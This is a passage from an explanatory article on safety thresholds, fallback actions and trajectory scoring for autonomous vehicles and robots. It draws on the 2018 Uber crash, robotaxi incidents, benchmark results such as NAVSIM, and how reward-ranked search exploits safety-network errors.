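If one trial fails, the number needed rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p, and with two failures it rises to 6.3/p.

A system that only just meets its target will usually fail the test. If its actions fail at a rate of one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 trials without a failure is only 5 per cent. At one in 10,000, the chance is 74 per cent, so a system needs a failure rate much lower than the target to pass reliably.

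Testing whether a car reduces the risk of death requires far more driving. About 41,000 people died on US roads in 2023, or one for every 128 million kilometres driven. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a car causes fewer deaths per kilometre than this would take about 380 million kilometres without a death. The evidence is weaker if the software changes in a way that could affect the result, or if the car keeps driving in the same conditions. For example, three thousand lane changes on the same empty road are little evidence of how safely the car changes lanes in heavy traffic.

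### False passes and false blocks

A false pass is an unsafe action that the safety network lets through, and a false block is a safe action that it rejects. Raising the threshold reduces false passes but increases false blocks. Behind the truck, falsely blocking "wait for a gap" would delay the passengers, while falsely passing "change left now" could kill someone, which is a reason to set a strict threshold.

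But unsafe actions are rare, so false blocks can outnumber correct ones. Suppose the car proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are unsafe. If the safety network blocks 90 per cent of the unsafe actions and 1 per cent of the safe ones, it correctly blocks 9 actions and wrongly blocks about 100, so more than nine in ten of its blocks are mistakes. If each false block makes the car brake suddenly, passengers will dislike it and the driver behind may hit the car. Engineers therefore have a strong reason to reduce false blocks, even though false passes are worse.

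Uber took this too far in a test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly switched its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

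About 1.2 seconds before the impact, with the car travelling at about 69 km/h, the software detected that a collision was imminent. It then held back the planned braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software was supposed to verify the hazard, or the operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over, but the operator had been looking at a phone.

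For that second, the software let "keep driving" pass when it was unsafe. The car covered about 19 metres and hit Herzberg at 63 km/h. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², the strongest braking Uber's software allowed, it would have hit her at just under 30 km/h. Real brakes take time to build up force, so the reduction in speed would have been smaller.

The car also had a poor fallback action. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software sounded a warning and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let the car brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable. The board gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

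### Calibrating the threshold on held-out data

Designers can also set the threshold using held-out data, meaning cases that the safety network did not see in training. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. For lane changes, it would work as follows:

1. Collect N unsafe actions that the network has not seen, and record their safety scores.
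2. Choose α, the largest acceptable share of unsafe actions that pass.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up.
4. Block every future action whose score is no higher than that one.

With 999 unsafe actions and an α of 1 per cent, the position is 990. If the 990th score is 0.9985, the car blocks every action that scores 0.9985 or less. A new unsafe action from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the car has at least a 99 per cent chance of blocking it.

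This guarantee limits only the share of unsafe actions that pass (false passes), so the car could meet it by blocking everything. The share of all proposals that are false passes also depends on how common unsafe actions are. If 1 proposal in 1,000 is unsafe and 1 per cent of those pass, then 1 proposal in 100,000 is a false pass.

An α of 1 per cent also needs at least 99 unsafe actions in the calibration data, and 0.1 per cent needs at least 999. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble that data, so calibrating on dry roads gives no guarantee in the rain. A car that always searches for the most rewarding action may also propose unsafe actions that differ from those in the calibration data.

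Another gap in Agrawal and colleagues' own system, which they acknowledge, is that the guarantee does not cover errors by the network that decides when to intervene. The user gives a robot an image of a situation to avoid, and the software measures how different the current situation is from the image. Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the threshold on this measure, but they apply the same threshold to the separate intervention network, which predicts how close the robot will come to the forbidden situation even if it does its best to avoid it.

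Those errors were substantial in a test with a simulated car that moved at a constant 1 metre per second and could only steer. The car had to stay at least half a metre from a chosen point. Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the threshold with 3,000 held-out images and an α of 0.5 per cent. Their error figures imply that the second network still rated about 8 per cent of unsafe states as safe, and about 3 per cent of safe states as unsafe. A learned fallback policy took control in 250 states from which the car could still avoid the forbidden area, and kept the car out of that area 92.4 per cent of the time.

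The threshold controlled how far the car kept from the point. Agrawal and colleagues calibrated it for distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres, and the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres. They did not have to retrain the network between settings.

### Varying the threshold with speed and setting

A fixed threshold allows the same collision risk at 40 km/h as at 80 km/h, although the car has four times the kinetic energy at the higher speed. To keep the expected impact energy constant, a designer could allow four times the collision risk at 40 km/h by lowering the threshold from 0.999 to 0.996.

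To keep the number of collisions per kilometre constant, the threshold must instead rise as the car slows. At 40 km/h the car covers half as much road in 10 seconds as at 80 km/h, so the allowed risk halves and the threshold rises to 0.9995. The stricter value is easier to defend in a city, where the car is more likely to meet pedestrians and cyclists, who can die in a collision at 40 km/h.

Designers could also calibrate a separate threshold for each setting, such as motorways, city streets and wet roads. Each threshold would need its own collection of unsafe examples, and the software would have to identify the setting correctly. If the threshold changed suddenly between settings, the car could abandon a lane change halfway through. Changing the threshold gradually would avoid this.

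Jin and colleagues instead tighten the limit gradually during training. They start with a loose limit because a strict one could make the learner settle on an overly cautious policy.

### When the safe set is empty

With a threshold of 0.9997, only "stay behind the truck" passes. With 0.99995, no action passes, and the car needs a fallback action.

| Fallback | What the car does behind the truck | Safety score |
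|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | brakes hard | 0.9950 |
| Highest safety score | stays behind the truck | 0.9999 |
| Least expected harm | stays, unless a crash while staying would be over 50 times as harmful as one while braking | 0.9999 |
| Handover to another controller | depends on the controller | unknown |

If the fallback is an emergency stop, a stricter threshold can make the car more dangerous. With a threshold of 0.9997, the car stays behind the truck, with a collision risk of 1 in 10,000. With a threshold of 0.99995, no action passes and the car brakes hard, with a risk of 1 in 200. Falling back to the action with the highest safety score avoids this problem, because the car then stays behind the truck at both thresholds.

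### Emergency stops

*Shared Information-Based Safe And Efficient Behavior Planning For Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes cars that exchange sensor data by radio. Each car can keep its lane, change left or change right. If the chosen action is unsafe, the software tries the others. If all three are unsafe, the software triggers an emergency stop without checking whether stopping is safe.

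Han and colleagues call an action safe if the car stays more than a set distance from the vehicles ahead until it stops or changes to another action. The definition ignores the vehicles behind, so hard braking behind the truck would count as safe, even though the car 25 metres back makes it the more dangerous choice. This omission matters less if every car follows the same rule, because each is then responsible for the gap in front of it, but the system is also meant for traffic that includes human drivers.

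In the driving simulator CARLA, cars using this method took no unsafe actions at any traffic density. Cars using a comparison method that only penalised collisions took 4,416 unsafe actions in the lightest traffic and 242,976 in the heaviest. In one test, the smallest gap between vehicles was 18.5 metres, exactly the minimum Han and colleagues set. These results show that the check worked as Han and colleagues defined it. They do not report how often the cars made emergency stops, so the results are little help in judging whether stopping was a good fallback.

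### Choosing the highest safety score

Jin and colleagues use the second fallback in the table. Their car follows the two-score rule, but if no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest risk.

Their risk measure is an average field strength rather than a probability. They imagine a field around each nearby vehicle, strongest close to the vehicle, and average its strength along the planned path, with more weight on the nearest points.

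On a simulated three-lane motorway, adding the safety mechanism reduced the collision rate from 0.07 to 0.03 per cent, while average speed fell only from 12.68 to 12.61 metres per second. In tests based on the recordings of German motorways, the collision rate fell from 0.05 to 0.02 per cent. With 100 test drives, rates this small must be measured over a unit shorter than a drive, such as a time step. Besides the fallback, the mechanism includes the ordinary safety limit and corrections to steering and acceleration, so the experiment does not show how much the fallback contributed.

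The highest safety score is a sensible choice when the scores are close to 1. It can be a bad choice when a collision is likely, because it ignores how severe the collision would be. Suppose a load falls off the truck and lands just in front of the car. These invented figures measure harm as the chance of a collision times the square of the impact speed:

| Action | Safety score | Impact speed | Expected harm |
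|---|---|---|---|
| Change left now | 0.40 | 15 m/s | 0.60 × 225 = 135 |
| Brake hard | 0.10 | 5 m/s | 0.90 × 25 = 22.5 |
| Stay in lane at the same speed | 0 | 22 m/s | 1 × 484 = 484 |

If the car takes the action with the highest safety score, it moves into the left lane. An emergency stop is more likely to end in a collision, but its expected harm is a sixth as large, so it is the better fallback here. It was the worse fallback when the car was just following the truck.

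### Choosing the least harm

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety filter for robots that reduces harm when it cannot prevent it. One network learns a safety score S, the lowest safety margin the robot would reach if it acted as safely as possible from then on, as in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. A negative margin means a violation, and its size measures how severe the violation is. The peak harm is the worst violation in a run.

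A second network receives the proposed action a and returns a corrected action a′. Zhang and colleagues train it to minimise:

‖a′ − a‖² + λ × max(0, τ − S(s, a′))

The first term keeps the correction small. The second term is zero when a′ passes the threshold τ, and its weight λ increases during training so that safety eventually outweighs keeping the correction small. If no action passes, the second term stays above zero, and minimizing it means making S as high as possible. The same formula therefore covers both cases without a separate fallback policy.

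A perfect version of the second network would choose an action whose score is within D²/λ of the best available, where D is the largest distance between any two actions. Switching to the best action can increase the first term by at most D², so the switch would be worthwhile if the gap in scores were any larger. If acceleration can range from −1 to 1, then D is 2, and a λ of 100 limits the gap to 0.04.

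In the simplest test, a point moving along a line had to stay within a marked section, although the rewards lay outside it. In 350 of the starting states, the point was already moving too fast to stop in time. FAITH kept the average peak harm from these states to 0.1499, the same as the mathematically best controller. The point never left the section from any of the other starting states. When the maximum λ was cut to a quarter of its usual value, peak harm more than doubled and almost every run that could have been safe became unsafe.

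Zhang and colleagues also tested FAITH on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot had to keep out of areas that represented people, and falling over did not count as unsafe. They compared FAITH against using no filter and against a simpler filter that corrects only the robot's walking speed and direction. The table shows the simpler filter's best result on each measure across the four settings they tried.

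| Measure | No filter | Simpler filter | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe runs, walking | 80.37% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| Safe runs after a push | 21.53% | 84.52% | 85.45% |
| Average peak harm when every method failed | 0.253 | 0.165 | 0.153 |

In the walking task, FAITH kept 97 per cent of the reward the robot earned without a filter. The simpler filter kept at most 90 per cent at the same level of safety. After a strong push, the robot with FAITH sometimes gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area.

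FAITH's lead after a push is less than one percentage point over 4,096 runs, which could be chance. Its advantage in peak harm over the simpler filter is also small compared with the variation between runs. The difference from using no filter is much clearer. Even a 99.95 per cent success rate is a modest safety record, because it means two failures in 4,096 walks, which by the rule for counting trials support a claimed failure rate of only about 1 in 650.

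Peak harm measures only how far the robot enters the protected area. Zhang and colleagues note that it leaves out impact severity and human injury. A version for cars would have to estimate both and compare harm to different people. Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated FAITH on a real humanoid robot, but did not measure its safety there.

### Handing over to another controller

Some designs switch to a different system when the usual one has no acceptable action. Agrawal and colleagues use their learned fallback policy. Jin and colleagues use a conservative second controller, built from standard formulas for following the vehicle ahead and tracking a path. If the risk is too high, their software picks the action with the highest estimated reward from all those between the learned network's command and the conservative one. This rule can still select the original risky command, but their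 reward includes a penalty for risk, which makes that less likely.

A person can also take over, but needs time to understand the situation, and Uber's operator had about a second. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, and remote staff may not be able to drive it. Waymo's remote assistants answer requests from the car's software and offer guidance, but do not control the car directly, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The car therefore needs an acceptable action to take while it waits for an answer.

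### When a stopped car blocks an ambulance

A stationary car can put people in danger even when nothing is approaching it and its collision-based safety score is close to 1. On 1 March 2026, a gunman in Austin, Texas, killed three people and injured 15. The Austin Chronicle reports that the first emergency call came at 1:58 am. About eight minutes later, a Waymo stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. Axios reports that the Waymo had been attempting a U-turn and was sideways across the road.

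A video of the incident shows a police officer moving the car within two minutes of reaching it (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The ambulance service said the delay did not significantly affect patient care, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). Up to five Waymos blocked emergency crews that night, according to a news headline listed in the AI Incident Database.

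These accounts do not establish why the car stopped, so it may not have run out of actions that passed a safety check. But a fallback that stops the car wherever it is could cause the same problem, and the car's collision score does not account for the people waiting for the ambulance.

Regulators responded within months. Texas introduced rules that require robotaxi companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). On 8 July, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wrote to all developers of driverless cars. In the letter, NHTSA (2026) described several cases in which cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. It called these failures a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are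 rare "edge cases". The agency planned to meet developers by the end of the month and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those that failed to deal with significant safety problems.

The letter named no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) concluded that the letter's target was Waymo, which then ran driverless cars in 11 US cities. In an interview published in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Morrison also rejected the argument that emergency crews can simply move a stopped car, saying they do not bring extra people to drive it away. NHTSA plans to define how automated cars must behave on the road, with tests to measure that behavior, and hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends.

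A designer can make stopping a better fallback by scoring where the car stops as well as the manoeuvre. The designer can add "pull over clear of the lane" as a separate candidate action and include a penalty for blocking the road in the expected cost. Both changes require the car to recognise an emergency scene and know where it would be out of the way.

A rule that always keeps the car moving would be no better. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its 4,488 robotaxis because they sometimes failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and Rivers reported at the end of the month that the company had not yet found a remedy. Waymo issued a second recall the same day because its cars had driven into closed motorway lanes. There were eleven such incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. California had barred the cars from its motorways days earlier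 (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Waymo responded to the second problem by keeping its robotaxis off motorways until it is confident that they can handle closed lanes.

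## Two-part scoring in current trajectory planners

An action like "change left now" doesn't specify details such as how sharply the car turns or how hard it accelerates. Many current planners work out these details before choosing what to do. A generator, usually a neural network, proposes dozens or hundreds of trajectories, each giving the car's position and speed over the next few seconds. One or more scorers rate the trajectories, and the car starts to follow the best one. A fraction of a second later, the planner repeats the process with new sensor data.

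The same manoeuvre can be safe or unsafe depending on the trajectory. If the car pulls out from behind the truck without accelerating, the faster car in the left lane reaches it after 3 seconds. If it pulls out while accelerating at 2 m/s², the faster car never gets closer than 5 metres. A trajectory planner can reject the first trajectory and keep the second, whereas a single safety score for "change left now" has to cover both.

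The scorer also has to assume less about what the car does next. The score for waiting depends on which gap the car later takes, but a four-second trajectory specifies what the car does for the first four seconds. Replanning weakens this advantage, since the car usually drives only the first part of each trajectory. Good scorers also cannot make up for a poor generator. If every proposed trajectory stays in the lane, the car will not overtake.

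### The PDM score

*NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark built from recorded driving, rates trajectories with the Predictive Driver Model (PDM) score. The name comes from a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, that uses this kind of score to choose among its own candidates. The formula is:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
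- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 if it leaves it.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route as a share of what PDM-Closed can cover without crashing, up to a maximum of 1.
- TTC (time-to-collision) is 0 if the car ever comes too close in time to a collision, assuming it holds its speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
- C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within set limits.

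The software simulates the car following its trajectory for four seconds, while other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does.

Suppose PDM-Closed could cover 100 metres in four seconds. The car covers 88 metres if it waits behind the truck. If it pulls out and accelerates at only 1 m/s², it would cover 96 metres, but the faster car hits it from behind after 3.7 seconds. The result depends on whether that collision counts:

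| Term | Change left now, collision counted | Change left now, collision ignored | Wait for a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| DAC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| EP | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| TTC | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted average | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| PDM score | 0 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

NAVSIM does not count collisions in which another vehicle rear-ends the car. If the time-to-collision term also ignores the vehicle behind, as the middle column assumes, pulling out scores higher than waiting. NAVSIM's developers acknowledge that it gives little importance to what is behind the car. The two dangerous actions behind the truck, changing lanes immediately and braking hard, are dangerous because of the vehicles behind the car.

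### How a multiplied gate differs from a threshold

NC and DAC act as gates, because a zero in either one makes the whole score zero. The DAC gate overlaps less with the weighted average. A trajectory that hits the vehicle in front will normally fail the time-to-collision term too, so its weighted average can't exceed 7/12. But a car that overtook the truck by driving on the grass could get a perfect average, and only the DAC gate would lower its score.

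A threshold on a learned safety score limits a probability, whereas the gate depends on whether the car crashes in one simulated future. A trajectory with a 3 per cent chance of a collision will usually pass the gate, because most possible futures contain no crash. The gate can also halve a score instead of setting it to 0. A trajectory that scrapes a traffic cone but is otherwise perfect scores 0.5, while one that avoids the cone with a late, hard swerve scores 0.17 if it achieves 40 per cent of the reference progress and fails on both time-to-collision and comfort. A strict threshold would rule out the trajectory that scrapes the cone. If every trajectory hits another vehicle, they all score 0, so the formula can't identify the least bad one.

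A planner on the road has to predict these terms because it does not know the future. The planner that won the 2024 NAVSIM competition used a network trained to predict them for many sample trajectories. It combined the predictions with a score for resemblance to human driving and chose the trajectory with the best combined score. It reached a PDM score of 91.3 out of 100, compared with 83.9 for TransFuser, the single-trajectory planner it extended.

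A strict gate can become lenient when it uses a predicted probability. Suppose a planner multiplies the weighted averages in the last two columns by the predicted chance of no collision. Pulling out then scores 0.970 × 0.983 = 0.954 and waiting scores 0.9995 × 0.95 = 0.950, so the car pulls out. Mhamed and Gu found this weakness when they multiplied rewards by a safety probability. A threshold of 0.999 on the same prediction would have kept the car behind the truck.

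### A learned critic that chooses from 32 trajectories

In *RAPiD*, Reddy, Barua and colleagues (2026) use one learned critic instead of separate scorers. They started with a diffusion planner, a network that turns random noise into a trajectory through repeated corrections. It took 101 milliseconds per plan, more than the 90 that Kapse allows for everything from sensing to command. They then trained a faster copy that needs only two corrections and takes 18 milliseconds. The copy produces 32 trajectories at once, and the car follows the one with the highest critic score.

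RAPiD's critic learned from human trajectories and from those of the original planner, each with a reward based on an extended PDM score that also penalises speeding and following too closely. The critic estimates the long-term total of this reward, so its output, a Q-value, combines safety, comfort and progress. RAPiD has no separate safety score and no threshold, so a slightly lower Q-value could mean either a higher risk of collision or a slower trip.

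To find out whether the critic helped, Reddy and colleagues compared it with a random choice in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded driving, with other vehicles reacting to the car:

| Method | Overall score | No-collision score | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trajectory | 79.20 | 0.943 | 0.872 |
| Random choice from 32 | 79.15 | 0.939 | 0.879 |
| Critic's choice from 32 | 82.13 | 0.955 | 0.885 |

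Generating more trajectories did not help without a way to rank them. With the critic ranking them, the fast copy nearly matched the original planner's score of 82.80. Generating more than 32 trajectories brought no further gain, possibly because a longer list gives the critic more chances to overrate a bad one.

The rule-based PDM-Closed scored 92.12 on the same test, well ahead of both. It also led on interPlan, a set of 80 unusual scenarios such as roadworks and accident sites, scoring 42 to RAPiD's 30. RAPiD was the best of the purely learned planners on interPlan, but only one point ahead of the original diffusion planner.

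### Collision risk as a penalty

SAFER, the system by Qu and colleagues from November 2026, does estimate collision risk separately. It then subtracts the risk from the expected reward:

score = predicted return − 50 × average collision probability

The return is the predicted reward over the next 1.6 seconds plus the estimated value of the state the car ends up in. For the score's second term, the planner averages the network's collision estimates for the 16 steps in that period. A collision that is certain from the first step lowers the score by 50 points, while one that is certain only at the last step lowers it by 50/16, or about 3. Enough reward can outweigh the risk of a collision, and the later the collision, the less reward this takes.

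The penalty is useful when no option is safe. In one simulated scene, another vehicle was driving alongside and about to cut in, and every candidate had a penalty between 19.7 and 39.2. Any strict threshold would have rejected them all. SAFER could still rank them, and it kept to the left edge of its reachable range, where the predicted risk was lowest.

The planner scores 270 candidate trajectories every tenth of a second and drives a weighted average of the 16 best, which smooths out random variation. Qu and colleagues point out that this average can score lower than the best candidate. If some good trajectories pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, their average could lead straight into it. A designer who added a threshold would have to apply it to the average as well as to the candidates.

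In CARLA, Qu and colleagues ran the same planner with and without the penalty. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 20.6 to 12.7 per 100 kilometres with the penalty, and the share of routes completed without a collision rose from 38 to 50 per cent. Collisions with vehicles fell only from 31.7 to 28.3, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. After further training on its own driving and on extra pedestrian scenarios, the system still had more than 20 collisions per 100 kilometres, although the traffic was dense.

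They also tested SAFER in MetaDrive on 100 recorded traffic scenes. They ran each scene once with the original traffic and once with an opponent steered towards a likely collision. The table compares SAFER with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning method, and CurricuVLM, which trains on specially generated dangerous scenarios.

| Method | Reward, ordinary traffic | Crash rate | Reward, with opponent | Crash rate with opponent |
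|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 43.3 | 18.3% | 38.4 | 30.5% |
| CurricuVLM | 52.3 | 16.0% | 48.9 | 25.1% |
| SAFER | 53.4 | 18.6% | 49.0 | 31.4% |

SAFER earned the highest reward of the methods tested but crashed about as often as SAC. The reward is mostly for progress along the route, and SAFER covered more of the route at a higher speed. Its risk estimate stayed close to zero before most of its collisions in CARLA, so subtracting that estimate barely lowered the scores of the actions that led to them.

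### A safety gate used only in training

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*, put the gate into the training reward. They began with a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in images and text and outputs driving actions. They collected the trajectories on which it crashed or left the road in simulation. For each one, software searched a bank of human trajectories for a similar one that would be safe in that scene, and the model learned to produce the correction. Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward:

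R = 2F + (1 − 0.5F) × M + 0.25 × F × P

F is 1 if the trajectory causes no at-fault collision, stays on the road and passes the time-to-collision check, and 0 otherwise. M, between 0 and 1, measures how large the safety margins are and how late any violation comes, and P measures progress. An unsafe trajectory (F = 0) scores M, which is at most 1. A safe trajectory (F = 1) scores 2 + 0.5M + 0.25P, which is at least 2, so it always ranks above an unsafe one.

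Suppose "change left now" fails the check with an M of 0.6, and waiting passes with an M of 0.8 and a P of 0.88. Changing left scores 0.6 and waiting scores 2 + 0.4 + 0.22 = 2.62. No amount of progress could close the gap. Safety margins still count after an action passes the check, and they can add up to twice as much to the score as progress can. The plain two-score rule ignores differences in safety margin between actions that pass.

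The scoring is used only during training. In the car, the trained model outputs one trajectory, and no safety score or gate checks it. Training makes unsafe trajectories rarer but does not prevent them all.

On NAVSIM, the full training raised the PDM score from 87.7 to 91.7. The separate terms show where the gain came from:

| Term | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 98.6 | 98.7 |
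| Stays on the road | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Time-to-collision | 95.4 | 95.9 |
| Progress | 81.1 | 87.2 |

The car stayed on the road more often and made more progress, but it collided almost as often as before. A no-collision score of 98.7 means that the car had at-fault collisions in at least 1.3 per cent of roughly 12,000 test scenes, or more than 150 scenes. The total score can't be calculated from these averages because, as *S2Planner* (2026) points out, the formula applies to each scene separately.

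### A critic that revises one trajectory

*Judge, Then Drive* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents CriticVLA, which improves a single trajectory instead of choosing among many. A vision-language-action model proposes a rough trajectory. The same model then writes a short assessment that marks six risks as true or false: collision, speed, direction, pedestrians, stop signs and traffic lights. It also suggests changes, such as "reduce speed", and produces a revised trajectory.

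The critic learned from 12.9 million flawed trajectories paired with corrections. About 2 million were the model's own, and the researchers made the rest by distorting good ones, for example by speeding them up or steering them into other vehicles. The risk labels have no threshold for rejecting a trajectory, so the car drives the revised trajectory even if the critic has marked a collision risk, and nothing scores the revision again. Because the same model proposes and assesses trajectories, it may miss a pedestrian in the first stage and again in its assessment.

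CriticVLA was tested on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA where other traffic reacts to the car. The driving score combines route completion with penalties for violations, and the success rate is the share of routes completed successfully.

| Version | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First trajectory only | 87.48 | 70.6% |
| Revision without a written assessment | 87.49 | 71.06% |
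| Written assessment, less training data | 87.97 | 72.27% |
| Full CriticVLA | 88.02 | 73.33% |

The full critic added 2.7 percentage points to the success rate, or about six routes out of 220. Writing the risks down seems to help, since a revision without the assessment added only half a percentage point.

Some of the large percentage gains reflect only a few routes. On one type of junction the success rate rose from 60 to 100 per cent, which is probably a rise from three routes to five, since the 220 routes were spread over 44 scenario types. On the 44 hardest routes, one revision raised the number of successes from 27 to 32, a second raised it to 33, and a third lowered it to 31. Yang and colleagues recommend revising only once.

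The four systems handle safety in four different ways:

| System | Trajectories compared | Role of safety | Threshold while driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPiD | 32 | mixed into one learned score | no |
| SAFER | 270 | separate score, subtracted as a penalty | no |
| RefineDrive | 1 | gate in the training reward | no |
| CriticVLA | 1, then revised | risk labels that guide the revision | no |

None of them applies the two-score rule in its strict form.

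### What the benchmarks can show

In NAVSIM, the planner outputs one trajectory per scene and can't react to the result. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore classifies NAVSIM as an open-loop test, meaning the car's actions don't affect what it sees next. Small errors can't build up, and the planner never has to recover from a bad position.

Planners and humans can also get similar totals with different safety scores. The best planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026) scored 94.6, almost the same as the 94.8 of the human drivers in the recordings. But the humans had perfect scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, while the planner had 99.1 and 99.2. The planner made up for this with a higher progress score, 91.6 against 87.5. The benchmark also raises the human figures by leaving out scenes in which the human scored below 0.8. Before this and other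 filtering, the human score was about 91.

Replayed traffic can make a planner look either less safe or safer than it is. A recorded driver never brakes for a car that pulls out, so the test can include a crash that a real driver would have prevented. The test also can't include a driver who reacts badly to the car. In the MetaDrive test, a replayed vehicle may hit a car that slows down in front of it, and the test counts this as a crash. Qu and colleagues had to switch off their training rule that harder braking must not raise the predicted risk for this test. NAVSIM ignores this kind of collision.

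Simulating traffic that reacts to the car can also distort scores. In nuPlan, recorded human trajectories scored 93.5 when the other traffic also followed the recording, but only 80.3 when it reacted to the car. The score fell because the recorded trajectories could not respond to the changed traffic. The 13-point drop is larger than most differences between competing planners.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduces a second version of NAVSIM that addresses some of these problems. The planner first drives the recorded scene for four seconds, with other vehicles reacting to it. It then plans again from several artificial viewpoints near the end of the human's path, some up to 2 metres to one side. The viewpoints closest to where the planner's own trajectory ended count the most. The final score is the product of the scores from the two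 stages, so a planner that drives well but recovers badly gets a low total.

The new score adds gates for driving direction and traffic lights. It also does not penalize a violation that the human driver committed in the same scene, such as crossing into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. For 83 planners, it explained about 80 per cent of the variation in full simulation results, compared with 70 per cent for a single stage. The comparison was with another simulator, so it does not show how well the score predicts performance on real roads.

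All these tests cover little driving given how rare crashes are. Bench2Drive's 220 routes of about 150 metres add up to 33 kilometres, while US police record one crash every 850,000 kilometres. NAVSIM's 12,000 four-second test scenes contain about 13 hours of driving. Even zero collisions across all of them would show only that a planner's collision risk is below about 1 in 4,000 per scene. The benchmarks are more useful for comparing two versions of one planner under the same conditions, as in the tests of RAPiD's critic and SAFER's penalty.

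### Safety checks in commercial systems

Waymo places a separate safety system between the planner and the vehicle to monitor every proposed trajectory. In January 2026, NVIDIA announced a similar division for its software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, in which an end-to-end network drives and conventional software runs alongside it as a safeguard. Mobileye checks its planner against its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formulas, which are written rules instead of a learned score.

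In 2022, Tesla presented a planner with a design close to two-part scoring. It generated candidate trajectories and checked them for collisions and comfort. Learned scorers also estimated how likely a human driver was to intervene and how closely each trajectory resembled human driving. Tesla has since moved to an end-to-end network and has revealed much less about what checks the network's output.

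The companies' public descriptions don't include how often these checks override the planner or how often those overrides are mistaken. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a check regularly prevents crashes or is rarely triggered.

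## When the safety network is wrong

A safety network that lets through only 1 per cent of unsafe actions can still lead the car into danger in more than a third of difficult scenes. This is because the car takes whichever of the permitted actions has the highest reward score, and risky driving often scores highest, since squeezing into a small gap or braking late saves time.

### How the search finds mistakes

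Suppose a planner compares 200 trajectories. Fifty are unsafe, and the reward network scores all 50 above every safe one. The safety network has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly passing each unsafe trajectory, independently of the others. The probability that it blocks all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5 per cent. In the other 39.5 per cent of cases, at least one unsafe trajectory passes, and the car chooses an unsafe one because it outranks every safe one.

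If the car instead chose at random among the trajectories that passed, it would take an unsafe one in about 0.3 per cent of scenes, assuming all 150 safe ones passed. Ranking by reward makes an unsafe choice about 120 times as likely with the same safety network.

The general formula is:

chance of choosing an unsafe action = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

Here p is the false-pass rate and m is the number of unsafe candidates with a higher reward score than the best safe one. Behind the truck, m is 1, because "change left now" is the only unsafe candidate that scores higher than waiting for a gap. Hard braking is unsafe too, but its reward score is so low that a false pass would make no difference. Generating more candidates to find a better trajectory also tends to increase m. If m is 50, limiting unsafe choices to 1 scene in 1,000 would require a false-pass rate of about 1 in 50,000.

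Errors on similar trajectories are rarely independent. If the 50 unsafe trajectories fall into five groups of ten, and the network is right or wrong about each group as a whole, the chance of an unsafe choice drops to 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. If it is right or wrong about all 50 together, the chance is 1 per cent.

Correlation makes failures rarer but harder to recover from. The average number of false passes per scene is 0.5 however correlated the errors are, so if all 50 share one error and pass together, this must happen in fewer scenes. A shared error is also likely to persist when the car plans again a tenth of a second later. An isolated error may disappear at that step, before the car has moved far, but a shared one can last for the whole lane change.

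### The optimizer's curse

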